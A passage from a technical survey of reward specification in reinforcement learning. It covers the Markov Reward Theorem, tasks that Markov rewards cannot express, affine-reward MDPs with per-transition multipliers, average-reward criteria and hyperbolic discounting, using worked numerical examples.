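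Their Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward r gives u(t·τ) = r(t) + γ(t)u(τ). Setting B to the empty history and dividing the utilities by p turns temporal γ-indifference into this equation, with r(t) = u(t). Conversely, if the equation holds, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives temporal γ-indifference.

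The theorem covers additive preferences (γ(t) = 1 throughout), the usual discounted return (γ(t) is a constant below 1) and tasks that end (γ(t) = 0 at the end). The table below shows how many numbers a designer must specify under each axiom for 50 states and two actions if every transition is possible.

| Axiom added to the four | Return | Numbers to specify |
|---|---|---|
| none | any u(τ) | one per trajectory |
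| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | 10,000 |
| temporal γ-indifference, constant γ | r(t) + γu(τ) | 5,001 |
| additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 5,000 |
| path-obliviousness | φ(s′) − φ(s) | 50 |

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers r(t) and γ(t) from comparisons. If a transition t can follow itself, experiencing it twice has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t). Dividing this by r(t), the utility of experiencing it once, and subtracting 1 gives γ(t). This fails when r(t) = 0, so the designer would then need to compare other continuations.

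To rank policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues compare the lotteries over the first n steps and prefer a policy if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point on. This rule covers average reward, since a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total. The rule can leave two policies unranked if the one with the better lottery keeps changing as n grows.

### A multiplier of zero

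Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness when γ(t) is always positive. Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for any non-negative γ(t), but their proof assumes γ(t) > 0, and the equivalence can fail at zero. Suppose the owner of a machine sells it for scrap and no longer cares what happens to it. If t is the sale, then γ(t) = 0 and t·A ≈ t·B for all futures A and B. But an owner who has not sold the machine may strictly prefer A to B, and memorylessness would then require t·A to be strictly better than t·B.

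In the 2022 version of memorylessness, multipliers are always positive, and tasks end because the world stops the process. Shakerinava and colleagues later amended the axiom in their work on lexicographic MDPs. Under the amended version, each event either leaves the designer's ranking of later lotteries unchanged or makes the designer indifferent between all of them. Events of the second type are terminal, and are exactly those with a multiplier of zero. This change does not make optimal policies any worse, because all actions are equally good after a terminal event.

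### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer may also state a task by sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies such tasks, along with partial rankings of policies and of fixed-length trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same expected return from the start and every other policy has a lower one. For each type of task, the paper gives cases that no Markov reward can express, and these cases have two different causes.

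The steady-state example has two states, and the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. The agent starts on the left, and action 2 keeps it there. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore behaves identically, so no reward can give it a lower return from the start. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories these policies produce. This hardly seems a defect of rewards, because the designer can still make action 1 the only optimal action in the right state, and a uniformly optimal policy will then take it if the agent ever begins there.

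The entailment example is more serious. The agent visits both states, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent visits each state once. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and y₁ and y₂ those on the right. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Each pair has the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. A sum of rewards cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid for a similar reason, because the right direction at one square depends on what the agent does at the others.

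Here Bowling and colleagues find a violation of temporal γ-indifference. The designer prefers action 2 on the right after action 1 on the left, and action 1 on the right after action 2 on the left. No positive multiplier can reverse the order of two continuations, and a multiplier of zero would make them equal. Adding the earlier action to the state removes the violation.

Both examples are small and artificial, so Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward expressed each set. In nearly all settings some sets were inexpressible, and the share that rewards could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Rewards could express more sets under a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies have different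 returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what designers want, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold in other environments.

The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each requirement on the policies becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear programme can then find suitable rewards, or prove that none exist, in polynomial time. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Whether a task can be expressed also depends on the environment. A task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate cannot settle the question by testing each environment separately.

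*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines objectives that designers use. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Markov rewards can express only a minority of the tasks in each class, but a particular task may still be expressible. For instance, a weighted sum of several rewards is itself an ordinary reward, so a designer who can fix the weights in advance can stay within the standard model.

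Other ways of stating objectives have gaps too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them by the rankings of policies they can produce. In linear temporal logic, a designer writes conditions such as "eventually reach the goal and never enter the fire". A reward machine bases rewards on a small memory of past events. Both can produce a ranking that Markov rewards cannot. In the example that shows this, the starting state is random and a policy takes each of its actions half of the time at every step, so its expected return under Markov rewards is an average over its actions and cannot depend on how they are combined. But if neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, a logical formula can only sort policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot rank three policies as good, middling and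 bad, as ordinary rewards can. The long-run average reward also has a gap, because it ignores any action that the agent takes only once.

### Outcomes and the risks behind them

Silviu Pitis argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that preferences should compare prospects rather than trajectories. A prospect consists of a state and the policy that the agent will follow from there, so all the risks are still unresolved. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, the trajectory is an uneventful trip. To judge it, a designer must decide whether to count what happened or what could have happened, and the second requires guessing how the driver would have reacted to an oncoming car.

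Besides the usual axioms for lotteries, he assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the past, and adds three axioms. First, policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there. Second, the ranking of plans must be the same just before an action and just after it, before the next state is drawn. Third, the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another must approach the value of never switching as n grows. The return is again a reward plus a positive multiplier times the return from the remaining steps, and the proof again compares two utility functions for the same preferences.

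Lotteries over trajectories answer the objection when the aim is to rank policies. The head-on collision is one of the trajectories in the overtaking policy's lottery, so its probability and utility lower that policy's expected return. A designer who dislikes the manoeuvre itself can also penalise it directly, because trajectories record actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that their approach is simpler, since it uses one extra axiom and a countable set of outcomes, while the set of prospects is continuous and high-dimensional.

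The objection is much stronger against methods that ask people to rate individual trajectories. A rater who sees only the uneventful trip may reward good luck. Asking people to compare prospects instead would avoid this, but Pitis concedes that people can hardly state such preferences. An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state, so to compare prospects that begin in different states, Pitis has to imagine a designer behind a "veil of ignorance". Showing raters several runs of the same policy would be a more practical way to make the risks visible.

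### Human choices that break the axioms

People regularly violate these axioms. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days take the $100 rather than wait another day for $110. Adding the same 100-day wait to both options reverses the preference, which memorylessness forbids. A 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which Pitis cites, concluded that the discounted utility model of human behaviour "has little empirical support".

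Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. The person who takes the $100 may still have wanted to wait. Pitis similarly attributes such violations to limited reasoning ability and sees no reason for a designer to copy them. Both replies are reasonable when the designer can state the goal directly, but they help less when an agent has to infer it from human choices. Inconsistent choices fit no utility function, so the agent also needs a theory of which choices were mistakes. Dropping the axioms altogether would not help because, as Pitis notes, past behaviour reveals little about future behaviour without strong assumptions about preferences.

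Not all violations of the axioms are mistakes. A person may think carefully and still have no view on how to trade justice against mercy, which violates completeness. Someone who would refuse any increase in danger, however large the gain in speed, violates continuity. The Markov Reward Theorem does not apply to such goals, and designers who take them seriously need models with several rewards or with incomplete rankings.

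## Affine-reward MDPs: a reward and a multiplier on every transition

In an affine-reward MDP (AR-MDP), each transition t has a positive reward multiplier m(t) as well as a reward r(t), and a trajectory that starts with t and continues with τ has the return

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

For a trajectory with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … and multipliers m₁, m₂, m₃, …, unrolling this rule gives

r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ + m₁m₂m₃r₄ + …

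The weight on each reward is the product of all earlier multipliers, which we can call the running product. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + m(s, a, s′)V(s′)].

The multiplier has to stay inside the average over next states because it can depend on which state the agent reaches. If a transition's multiplier is itself random, only its average matters; *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows this for multipliers between 0 and 1.

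Operations researchers have long used an equivalent model, in which P·m is a "transition rate" whose sum over next states can exceed 1. A multiplier of 2 then means that two copies of the process enter the next state, and each earns rewards from there on. Feinberg and Huang (2015) write in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* that such models have applications in marketing and population genetics, where one individual can leave several successors.

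### Choosing a road by what follows it

Suppose the agent can now choose its road to C. The plain road has r = 0 and m = 1. The investing road has r = −1 and m = 2. Taking it is like buying a bigger van that doubles a trader's earnings on every later trip. If C is worth V, the plain road is worth V and the investing road is worth −1 + 2V.

| Worth of C | Plain road | Investing road |
|---|---|---|
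| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent should invest if C is worth more than 1 and take the plain road if C is worth less. A constant discount factor cannot produce this switch because both roads lead to C. Both values then contain the same term γV, so the comparison depends only on the two immediate rewards.

The best action at C still does not depend on the road taken, since after the investing road the safe action gives a total of 7 and the gamble gives 6 on average. The agent therefore does not need to remember which road it took, although it does need to know what comes after each road when choosing between them.

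An ordinary MDP can represent the same problem with two copies of C, one of which has all its rewards doubled. But ten optional investments in a row, each with its own multiplier, can produce 1,024 different running products, and the ordinary MDP may need a copy of every later state for each product.

### The cliff

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a constant discount factor reverses the designer's preferences. An agent walks along the side of a cliff for ever, always in the same direction, on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

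| Plan | Designer's utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| stay low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| start in the middle, jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| stay in the middle for ever | 0 | −20 |
| start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| start high, jump down twice after one step | 60 | 60 |
| stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |

The right-hand column comes from choosing rewards that match the five plans ending on the low path. Waiting one step in the middle turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. Waiting one step on the high path turns 70 into 60, so the reward there must be 60 − 70γ. Each step on the middle path therefore gives 10 − 10γ more reward. Over an endless walk this difference adds up to 10, whatever γ is, but the designer thinks that staying high is 50 better than staying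 in the middle.

With a multiplier for each transition, all seven utilities fit:

| Transition | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

A step on the high path now earns a large reward of 25 but halves the value of everything after it. Staying there for ever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and leaving after one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. Pitis invented these utilities to illustrate the point. In either model the best plan is to reach the low path as soon as possible, but the difference between the models matters for agents that fall short of that plan.

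### Why the best policy still needs no memory

Suppose the agent has reached state s by a trajectory τ with running product m(τ). If it continues with τ′, its return is

u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′).

The first term is fixed and m(τ) is positive, so neither changes the ranking of the possible continuations. By the Markov property, the expected value of u(τ′) depends on the past only through s. The best continuation from s is therefore the same regardless of the past.

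Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build a memoryless optimal policy by taking, in each state, the first action of some policy that is optimal from there. Their proof needs to choose these actions more carefully. Suppose that in some state the agent can either wait there, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, or collect a reward of 1 and stop. "Wait once, then collect" is optimal, and its first action is to wait. But an agent that follows the memoryless policy built from that action waits for ever and gets no reward.

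Collecting the reward immediately is still an optimal memoryless policy in this example. To exclude such cases in general, we need an assumption about the distant future, such as Pitis's axiom about switching policies after n steps. The example violates that axiom because waiting n steps and then collecting is worth 1 for every n, but waiting for ever is worth 0.

The argument fails if a multiplier is negative. Suppose a third road to C has r = 0 and m = −1, as if the agent had bet against its own later earnings. The safe action at C then gives −4 and the gamble −3.5 on average, so the agent should gamble. After two such roads, the running product is positive again and the agent should play safe. The agent therefore has to remember the sign of the running product, which takes one bit. It doesn't need to remember the product's size, because that still scales all options equally.

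To compute the best policy with negative multipliers, we keep two values for each state, the highest expected return V₊(s) and the lowest, V₋(s). In the Bellman equation for V₊, a transition with a positive multiplier uses V₊(s′) and one with a negative multiplier uses V₋(s′). The equation for V₋ takes a minimum instead of a maximum and swaps the two values. This doubles the number of states, and a memoryless policy on the doubled state set is again optimal, as long as the absolute values of the multipliers satisfy a convergence condition of the kind described next.

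### When the expected return is finite

If all multipliers are at most some b < 1, the convergence proof for the discounted return works with b in place of γ. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes this for discount factors that depend on the state, the action and the next state, then covers weaker conditions.

Multipliers above 1 need not make the return infinite. Pitis changes the cliff example so that an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half of the time and slides down to the middle. He also raises the multiplier for this action from 0.5 to 1.2. Let U be the value of trying to stay high and jumping to the low path after a fall. Then

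U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

so U = 182.5. On the trajectory where the agent never trips, the weights grow like 1.2ⁿ and the return is infinite. But the chance of staying up for n steps is only 0.5ⁿ, so the average weight of the high path after n steps is 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

The general condition has the same form. For a stationary policy π, let M_π be the matrix whose entry for s and s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′, with each transition weighted by its multiplier. The entries of M_πⁿ are the average running products after n steps, grouped by the state the agent reaches. If r_π is the vector of expected next rewards, the policy's values are r_π + M_π r_π + M_π² r_π + …, and this sum converges if M_πⁿ tends to zero. Pitis calls this condition long-run discounting and proves that it follows from his axioms when there are finitely many states and the policies'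 values are varied enough.

A return with a finite mean can have infinite variance. In the tripping example, the variance is finite only if the multiplier for staying high is below √2, about 1.41. With a multiplier of 1.5, the expected return is 340 but the variance is infinite, so an agent that estimated the value by averaging observed returns would see long runs of low returns and an occasional enormous one.

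Richard Meyer (1976) and Larry Epstein (1983) derived similar return formulas but concluded that no multiplier can exceed 1. They assumed that every trajectory has a utility within a common bound. If an agent could repeat a transition with a multiplier above 1 forever, the bound would fail. Pitis replies that such a trajectory may be impossible, like a chess game in which one player makes the same pawn move on every turn, or may have probability zero, as in the tripping example. His reply is convincing as long as the designer has checked which transitions the agent can repeat.

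Economists also work with discount factors above 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a study of government spending in which a shock raises the discount factor to 1.02. Their condition, eventual discounting, requires that for some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n discount factors is below 1 from every starting state. For example, if the factors alternate between 1.2 and 0.5, a single step can increase the weight on the future, but any two consecutive steps multiply it by 0.6. One update of value iteration can therefore increase the error, but any two consecutive updates reduce it.

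Under this condition and standard continuity assumptions, Stachurski and Zhang prove that an optimal policy exists, that the values satisfy the Bellman equation, and that value iteration and policy iteration converge. They also show that the condition is often necessary. Their discount factor depends on a process the agent cannot influence, such as the state of the economy. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) attaches the factor to transitions of such a process.

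On the investing road, however, the agent chooses its multiplier, so the condition has to hold for every policy. Feinberg and Huang call a model transient if the expected running product, summed over all steps, stays below the same bound under every stationary policy. An efficient algorithm can check this when there are finitely many states and actions.

Otherwise, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the investing road leads back to the start, where the agent can take it again, and C is worth 4. Investing n times and then going to C is worth 1 + 3 × 2ⁿ, so investing once more before going to C always increases the return. But an agent that invests forever never earns anything, and its losses grow without limit. So no policy is optimal, and the Bellman equation V = max(4, −1 + 2V) has no finite solution.

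If C is worth only 0.5, the best policy is to go there at once. The equation V = max(0.5, −1 + 2V) now has two solutions, 0.5 and 1. The wrong solution, 1, makes investing look better than leaving, so an agent that relied on it would invest for ever. Value iteration finds the right solution if it starts from 0, but it stays at 1 if it starts there and diverges if it starts higher.

*Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) studies the case where agents minimise non-negative costs and the update is a contraction under some policies but not others. If the non-contractive policies cannot be optimal, the Bellman equation has a unique solution, and forms of value and policy iteration work. Otherwise, the optimal costs may not solve the equation.

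### Converting the model into an ordinary MDP

Multipliers between 0 and 1 can be treated as continuation probabilities, just as a constant discount factor can. In the new model, the process continues after each transition t with probability m(t) and otherwise stops. The expected sum of rewards in this model equals the expected return in the original.

This conversion also lets the cliff example use a constant discount factor of 0.9. The designer keeps the rewards that go with the multipliers and adds a 4/9 chance of stopping after each step on the high path and a 1/36 chance after each step in the middle. Constant discounting is therefore too narrow for this example only if the designer must keep the three states and the true transition probabilities.

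A multiplier of 2 cannot be a probability. For transient models there is a more general conversion, which Feinberg and Huang trace to Arthur Veinott and Alan Hoffman. Let h(s) be the highest expected return from s if every reward were 1:

h(s) = 1 + maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′)m(s, a, s′)h(s′).

Now divide the original Bellman equation by h(s), and write r(s, a) for the average reward:

V(s)/h(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a)/h(s) + Σₛ′ [P(s, a, s′)m(s, a, s′)h(s′)/h(s)] × V(s′)/h(s′) }.

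This is the Bellman equation of a new model with values V/h, rewards r/h and the numbers in square brackets as transition probabilities. They are valid probabilities because, by the definition of h, they add up to at most 1 − 1/h(s) for each action. The process stops with the remaining probability, which is at least 1/h(s). The conversion divides the value of every action in a state by the same positive number, so the best actions do not change.

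For the cliff with tripping, h is 10 on the low and middle paths and 17.5 on the high path. An agent that tries to stay high faces these probabilities in the new model:

| Next state | P | m | h(s′)/h(s) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.600 |
| middle | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.571 | 0.343 |
| stop | – | – | – | 0.057 |

The reward for the attempt becomes 25/17.5, and the value of the high path becomes 182.5/17.5 ≈ 10.43. Jumping down immediately is worth 70/17.5 = 4 in the new model, so trying to stay high is still better.

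The conversion divides every policy's value from state s by h(s), so it also preserves the order of suboptimal policies from each state. The new model is an ordinary MDP that always has some chance of stopping, so the fundamental theorem applies, and a transient AR-MDP keeps all seven properties of the standard model, including a stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal policy. The largest value of h, written H, measures how hard the problem is. Value iteration behaves roughly as it would with a discount factor of 1 − 1/H, which is about 0.94 in the tripping example.

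The linear programme also still works if m(s, a, s′) replaces γ inside the sum in each balance constraint. The variable μ(s, a), previously a discounted frequency, becomes the expected sum of the running product over the agent's visits to s and a. The expected return is still Σ μ(s, a)r(s, a).

Both conversions are tools for calculation. A planner with a complete model can replace the probability 0.5 with 0.343, but an agent learning on a real cliff will still trip half of the time, so it needs the multipliers themselves.

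### Matching only the optimal values

Pitis also constructs an ordinary MDP that leaves the transition probabilities alone. Let U*(s) be the optimal value of state s in the AR-MDP, and U*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. For any constant γ below 1, define a new reward

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × (expected U* of the next state).

The values U* then satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation with reward R and discount factor γ, so the MDP with this reward and discount factor (the "optimizing MDP") has the same optimal values and policies as the AR-MDP.

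It can give every other policy the wrong value. Suppose an agent on the high path never discovers that it can jump from the middle to the low path. It should stay where it is, for a true value of 50. But under the rewards R with γ = 0.9, staying high appears to be worth −30, while jumping to the middle and staying there appears to be worth −20 (see the right-hand column in the table of cliff plans). The agent therefore jumps and gets a true value of −2.

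Pitis derives an exact formula for the gap between a policy's true value and its value in the optimizing MDP. The gap is linear in how far the policy falls short of the optimum in each state. This gives some reason to expect that policies closer to the optimum in the optimizing MDP also have higher true value, but two suboptimal policies can still rank in the opposite order by true value.

The substitute rewards also fit only one environment. With C worth 4 and γ = 0.9, they are 0.4 for the plain road and 3.4 for the investing road. If the value of C later falls to 0.5, these rewards still put the investing road ahead by 3, although the plain road is now better. The original numbers, r = −1 and m = 2, rank the roads correctly in both cases.

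This limits what an observer can learn from watching an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can use an ordinary reward and a constant discount factor to explain any optimal behaviour in an AR-MDP, so even a perfect explanation is not evidence that the expert's multipliers are constant. To detect varying multipliers, the observer would need to see the expert choose after the value of later states has changed, or ask about plans that the expert would never follow.

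### Learning with multipliers

Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each transition it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, which in the standard model is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). In an AR-MDP the target is

r + m(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

If the best estimate at C is 4, the target for the investing road is −1 + 2 × 4 = 7. The agent receives two numbers after every transition instead of one, but the code hardly changes. Many programs already multiply the value of the next state by a flag that is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 otherwise, and the multiplier generalises that flag.

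A multiplier above 1 enlarges errors. If the agent overestimates C by 1, the target for the investing road is 2 too high. In a transient model, errors still shrink with each update if we measure them relative to h. Suppose two tables of estimates differ in every state s by at most d × h(s). After an update they differ by at most d × (h(s) − 1), which is at most 1 − 1/H times the previous bound. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning with a table relies on a contraction of this kind, so it also applies here. It doesn't cover neural networks, for which ordinary Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee either.

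Shaping needs a similar change. To add a potential φ without affecting the optimal policies, the designer gives a bonus of

m(s, a, s′)φ(s′) − φ(s)

for each transition. The intermediate potentials then cancel as they do in the standard model, and after n steps the bonuses add up to the running product times φ(sₙ), minus φ(s₀). The first term vanishes on average if the average running product tends to zero.

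The usual shaping bonus, which has a constant in place of m, can make the agent choose the wrong road. Suppose C is worth 4, and let φ be 4 at C and 0 elsewhere. The correct bonuses are 4 for the plain road and 8 for the investing road. Shaping reduces the value of C to 4 − 4 = 0, so the totals are 4 and 7, the same as without shaping. If the designer ignores the multiplier and gives a bonus of 4 on both roads, the totals are 4 and 3, and the agent takes the plain road.

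Choosing the multipliers may be harder than using them. Small changes can have large effects. Pitis points out that raising a constant discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady stream of rewards by more than 10%. The right multiplier also depends on the length of a time step, since 0.81 for one step corresponds to 0.9 for each of two steps half as long. Pitis suggests asking people instead for long-run weights, which measure how much being in one state now contributes to later visits to another. Values change in proportion to these weights. But the weights depend on the policy, so the designer would have to ask again whenever the policy changed.

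### Transition-based discounting in practice

White's motivation for using multipliers was practical. She proposes separating the environment (states, actions and transition probabilities) from the task (including a reward and a discount γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition), so several tasks can share one environment. To predict whether a robot will hit a wall, for instance, the designer sets the discount to 0 whenever a move leaves the robot where it was.

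The proposal also removes the division between tasks that end and tasks that continue. In one of White's examples, an agent moves left or right along a chain of three states. Going right from the third state finishes the task and returns the agent to the first. A discount of 0 on that transition cuts off later rewards, so the task needs no special final state. A discount that depends only on the state would fail here, because if entering the first state cut off later rewards, stepping left from the second state would also end the task. The designer could fix this by adding a state for every transition, but an environment with 50 states and two actions would then need up to 5,050 states.

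For a fixed policy, White proves that the update is a contraction if the policy sometimes makes a transition with a discount below 1. The proof weights the error in each state by how often the policy visits that state. It covers discounts up to 1, and Pitis left to later work the question of whether learning algorithms converge with multipliers above 1.

White tested the idea on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination, with a small penalty for each turn, doubled when the passenger is on board. The discount was 0.99 except at the pickup. With a pickup discount of 0.1, the taxi approached the passenger from a direction that saved turns later, and its total reward was −7.7. With a pickup discount of 0, the part of the trip after the pickup did not count, so the taxi minimised its turns on the way to the passenger, made more turns afterwards and scored −8. When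 the discount of 0 depended on the state instead of the transition, the taxi picked up the passenger but then stayed near the pickup point and never completed the delivery.

The difference between −7.7 and −8 is small, and it comes from a single route in a task designed to illustrate the method. The experiment also used the discount to help find a good policy, and judged the result by the undiscounted total. An AR-MDP's multipliers are part of the goal, so they need a different test. An experimenter could ask people to rank complete trajectories, including bad ones, and check whether a reward and a multiplier for each transition predict new rankings better than a reward alone.

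The two papers that derive the AR-MDP from preferences contain no experiments. Pitis left others to test whether the model is useful in practice, and in 2022 Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh called for efficient learning algorithms and for real tasks in which preferences are memoryless but not additive. Research on variable discounts has continued, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026), which uses state-dependent discounting for "temporal adaptation". Better learning with such discounts would support White's use of them, but it would not show whether people's goals contain multipliers, or whether agents can learn reliably when some multipliers exceed 1.

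## Average reward and non-exponential discounting

A discount factor below 1 keeps an endless sum finite, but it makes rewards in the distant future worth almost nothing. A designer who wants a machine to run well for ever, and who cares about every step equally, can instead rank policies by their long-run average reward,

g = lim (1/N) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N] as N grows.

If the averages don't converge, we take their lower limit. Every reward has the same weight, but any finite number of rewards has no effect on the long-run average.

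### Gain and bias

A policy's gain is its average reward. If the owner of the machine from the earlier example repairs it whenever it is worn, it is good four fifths of the time, so the gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. If the owner never repairs it, it eventually wears out and the gain is 5.

The gain of 7.6 is the same from both states, although starting with a good machine is clearly better. The bias h(s) measures this head start. Over a large number of steps N, the expected total from state s is about Ng + h(s), with h(good) = 1.92 and h(worn) = −7.68. When the best gain is the same from every state, the optimality equation is

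g + h(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + h(s′)].

In the worn state, repairing gives −2 + 1.92 = −0.08 and running gives 5 − 7.68 = −2.68, so the owner should repair. The equation still holds if the same constant is added to every h, so it determines only differences in bias. If the best gain depends on the starting state, the agent must first find the actions that preserve that gain, then compare their biases.

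Fact 5 fails because the factor on the rest of the return is now 1. If two lists of values differ by 3 in every state, they still differ by 3 after an update. Value iteration on the machine therefore never converges, and its values eventually grow by about 7.6 per update. A common remedy is to subtract the value of one reference state after each update, which leaves only the differences between states. This works for the machine but can fail in a process that cycles. If two states alternate, with rewards of 1 and 0, the difference between their values switches between 1 and 0 forever.

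### Blackwell optimality

Without a contraction, we need another way to show that a simple optimal policy exists. For every γ below 1, the fundamental theorem gives an optimal stationary deterministic policy, and a finite model has only finitely many such policies. Each policy's value from a given state solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or cross finitely many times. Beyond the last crossing, the ranking no longer changes, so a single policy is optimal from every state for all γ between some threshold and 1. This policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell. For the machine, repairing only when worn is optimal for every γ above about 0.68.

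A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. As γ approaches 1, a stationary policy's discounted return, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its average reward. For a policy with memory, the lower limit of the average reward cannot exceed the lower limit of this product, so memory does not help. Finite MDPs therefore still have a stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal policy under average reward.

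Many other policies are also optimal for the average, and some of them behave badly for a long time. An owner who leaves the machine worn for the first million steps before starting to repair it still averages 7.6, but loses 2.6 in reward per step of delay, or 2.6 million in total. No single postponement changes the average, but postponing forever lowers it to 5. Comparing −0.08 with −2.68 in the optimality equation prevents this mistake. The rule of Bowling and colleagues, which compares expected totals from some step on, also ranks the late repairer lower.

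A designer can rule out such delays by choosing the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. Blackwell optimality is slightly stricter. If an agent can collect a reward of 1 either now or at the next step, with the same future otherwise, both choices have the same gain and bias. But collecting it now gives a higher discounted return for every positive γ below 1, so only that choice is Blackwell optimal.

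### Learning for the long run

For γ near 1, the discounted value of a state is roughly g/(1 − γ) + h(s). With γ = 0.99, the machine's value is about 762 when good and 752 when worn, so a learner has to detect a difference of 10 between two much larger numbers. Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward, which leaves values of about 2 and −8.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the average reward. The learner can keep a moving average of observed rewards or update its estimate using its prediction errors. The paper applies the moving average to soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that also encourages varied actions. Even with centering, performance declined in some tasks with long horizons (large γ).

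Many benchmark tasks end when the agent fails, so researchers have to make them endless by restarting them. Restarting can change the goal. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that it balances a pole, and restarting after a fall is immediate and carries no penalty, every policy has an average reward of 1. The designer can add a penalty for restarting, but according to the 2025 paper, the choice of which transition to penalise can significantly affect performance.

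*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) tests an average-reward method on endless versions of a pole-balancing task, a walk across a frozen lake and blackjack. Over ten training runs per task, the average distance between the policy's parameters and their estimated optimum fell steadily. The estimate came from long runs of the same algorithm, so the experiment supports convergence but does not show that the method's policies obtain more reward than those of discounted methods.

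### When the weight depends on the delay

Average reward does not depend on when a reward arrives. Hyperbolic discounting instead weights a reward delayed by t steps by 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way, though it notes that the model's accuracy is disputed.

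Suppose k = 1 and an agent can choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 15 one step later. Their discounted values are 10 and 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. If both rewards are five steps further away, their discounted values are 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Five steps later it faces the original choice and takes the 10. This preference reversal happens without any new information, because the agent recomputes the weights from its current time step.

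A constant discount factor cannot cause a reversal, because the extra delay multiplies both rewards by γ⁵.

The reward the agent gets depends on whether it foresees the reversal and can commit to a plan in advance. Economists trace this analysis to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Suppose the agent can also take a reward of 2 now and give up the later choice.

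| Agent | Decision now | Outcome | Worth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | declines the 2 and plans to wait for the 15 | 10 after five steps | 1.67 |
| committed | declines the 2 and binds itself to wait | 15 after six steps | 2.14 |
| sophisticated | expects to take the 10 later, so takes the 2 | 2 now | 2.00 |

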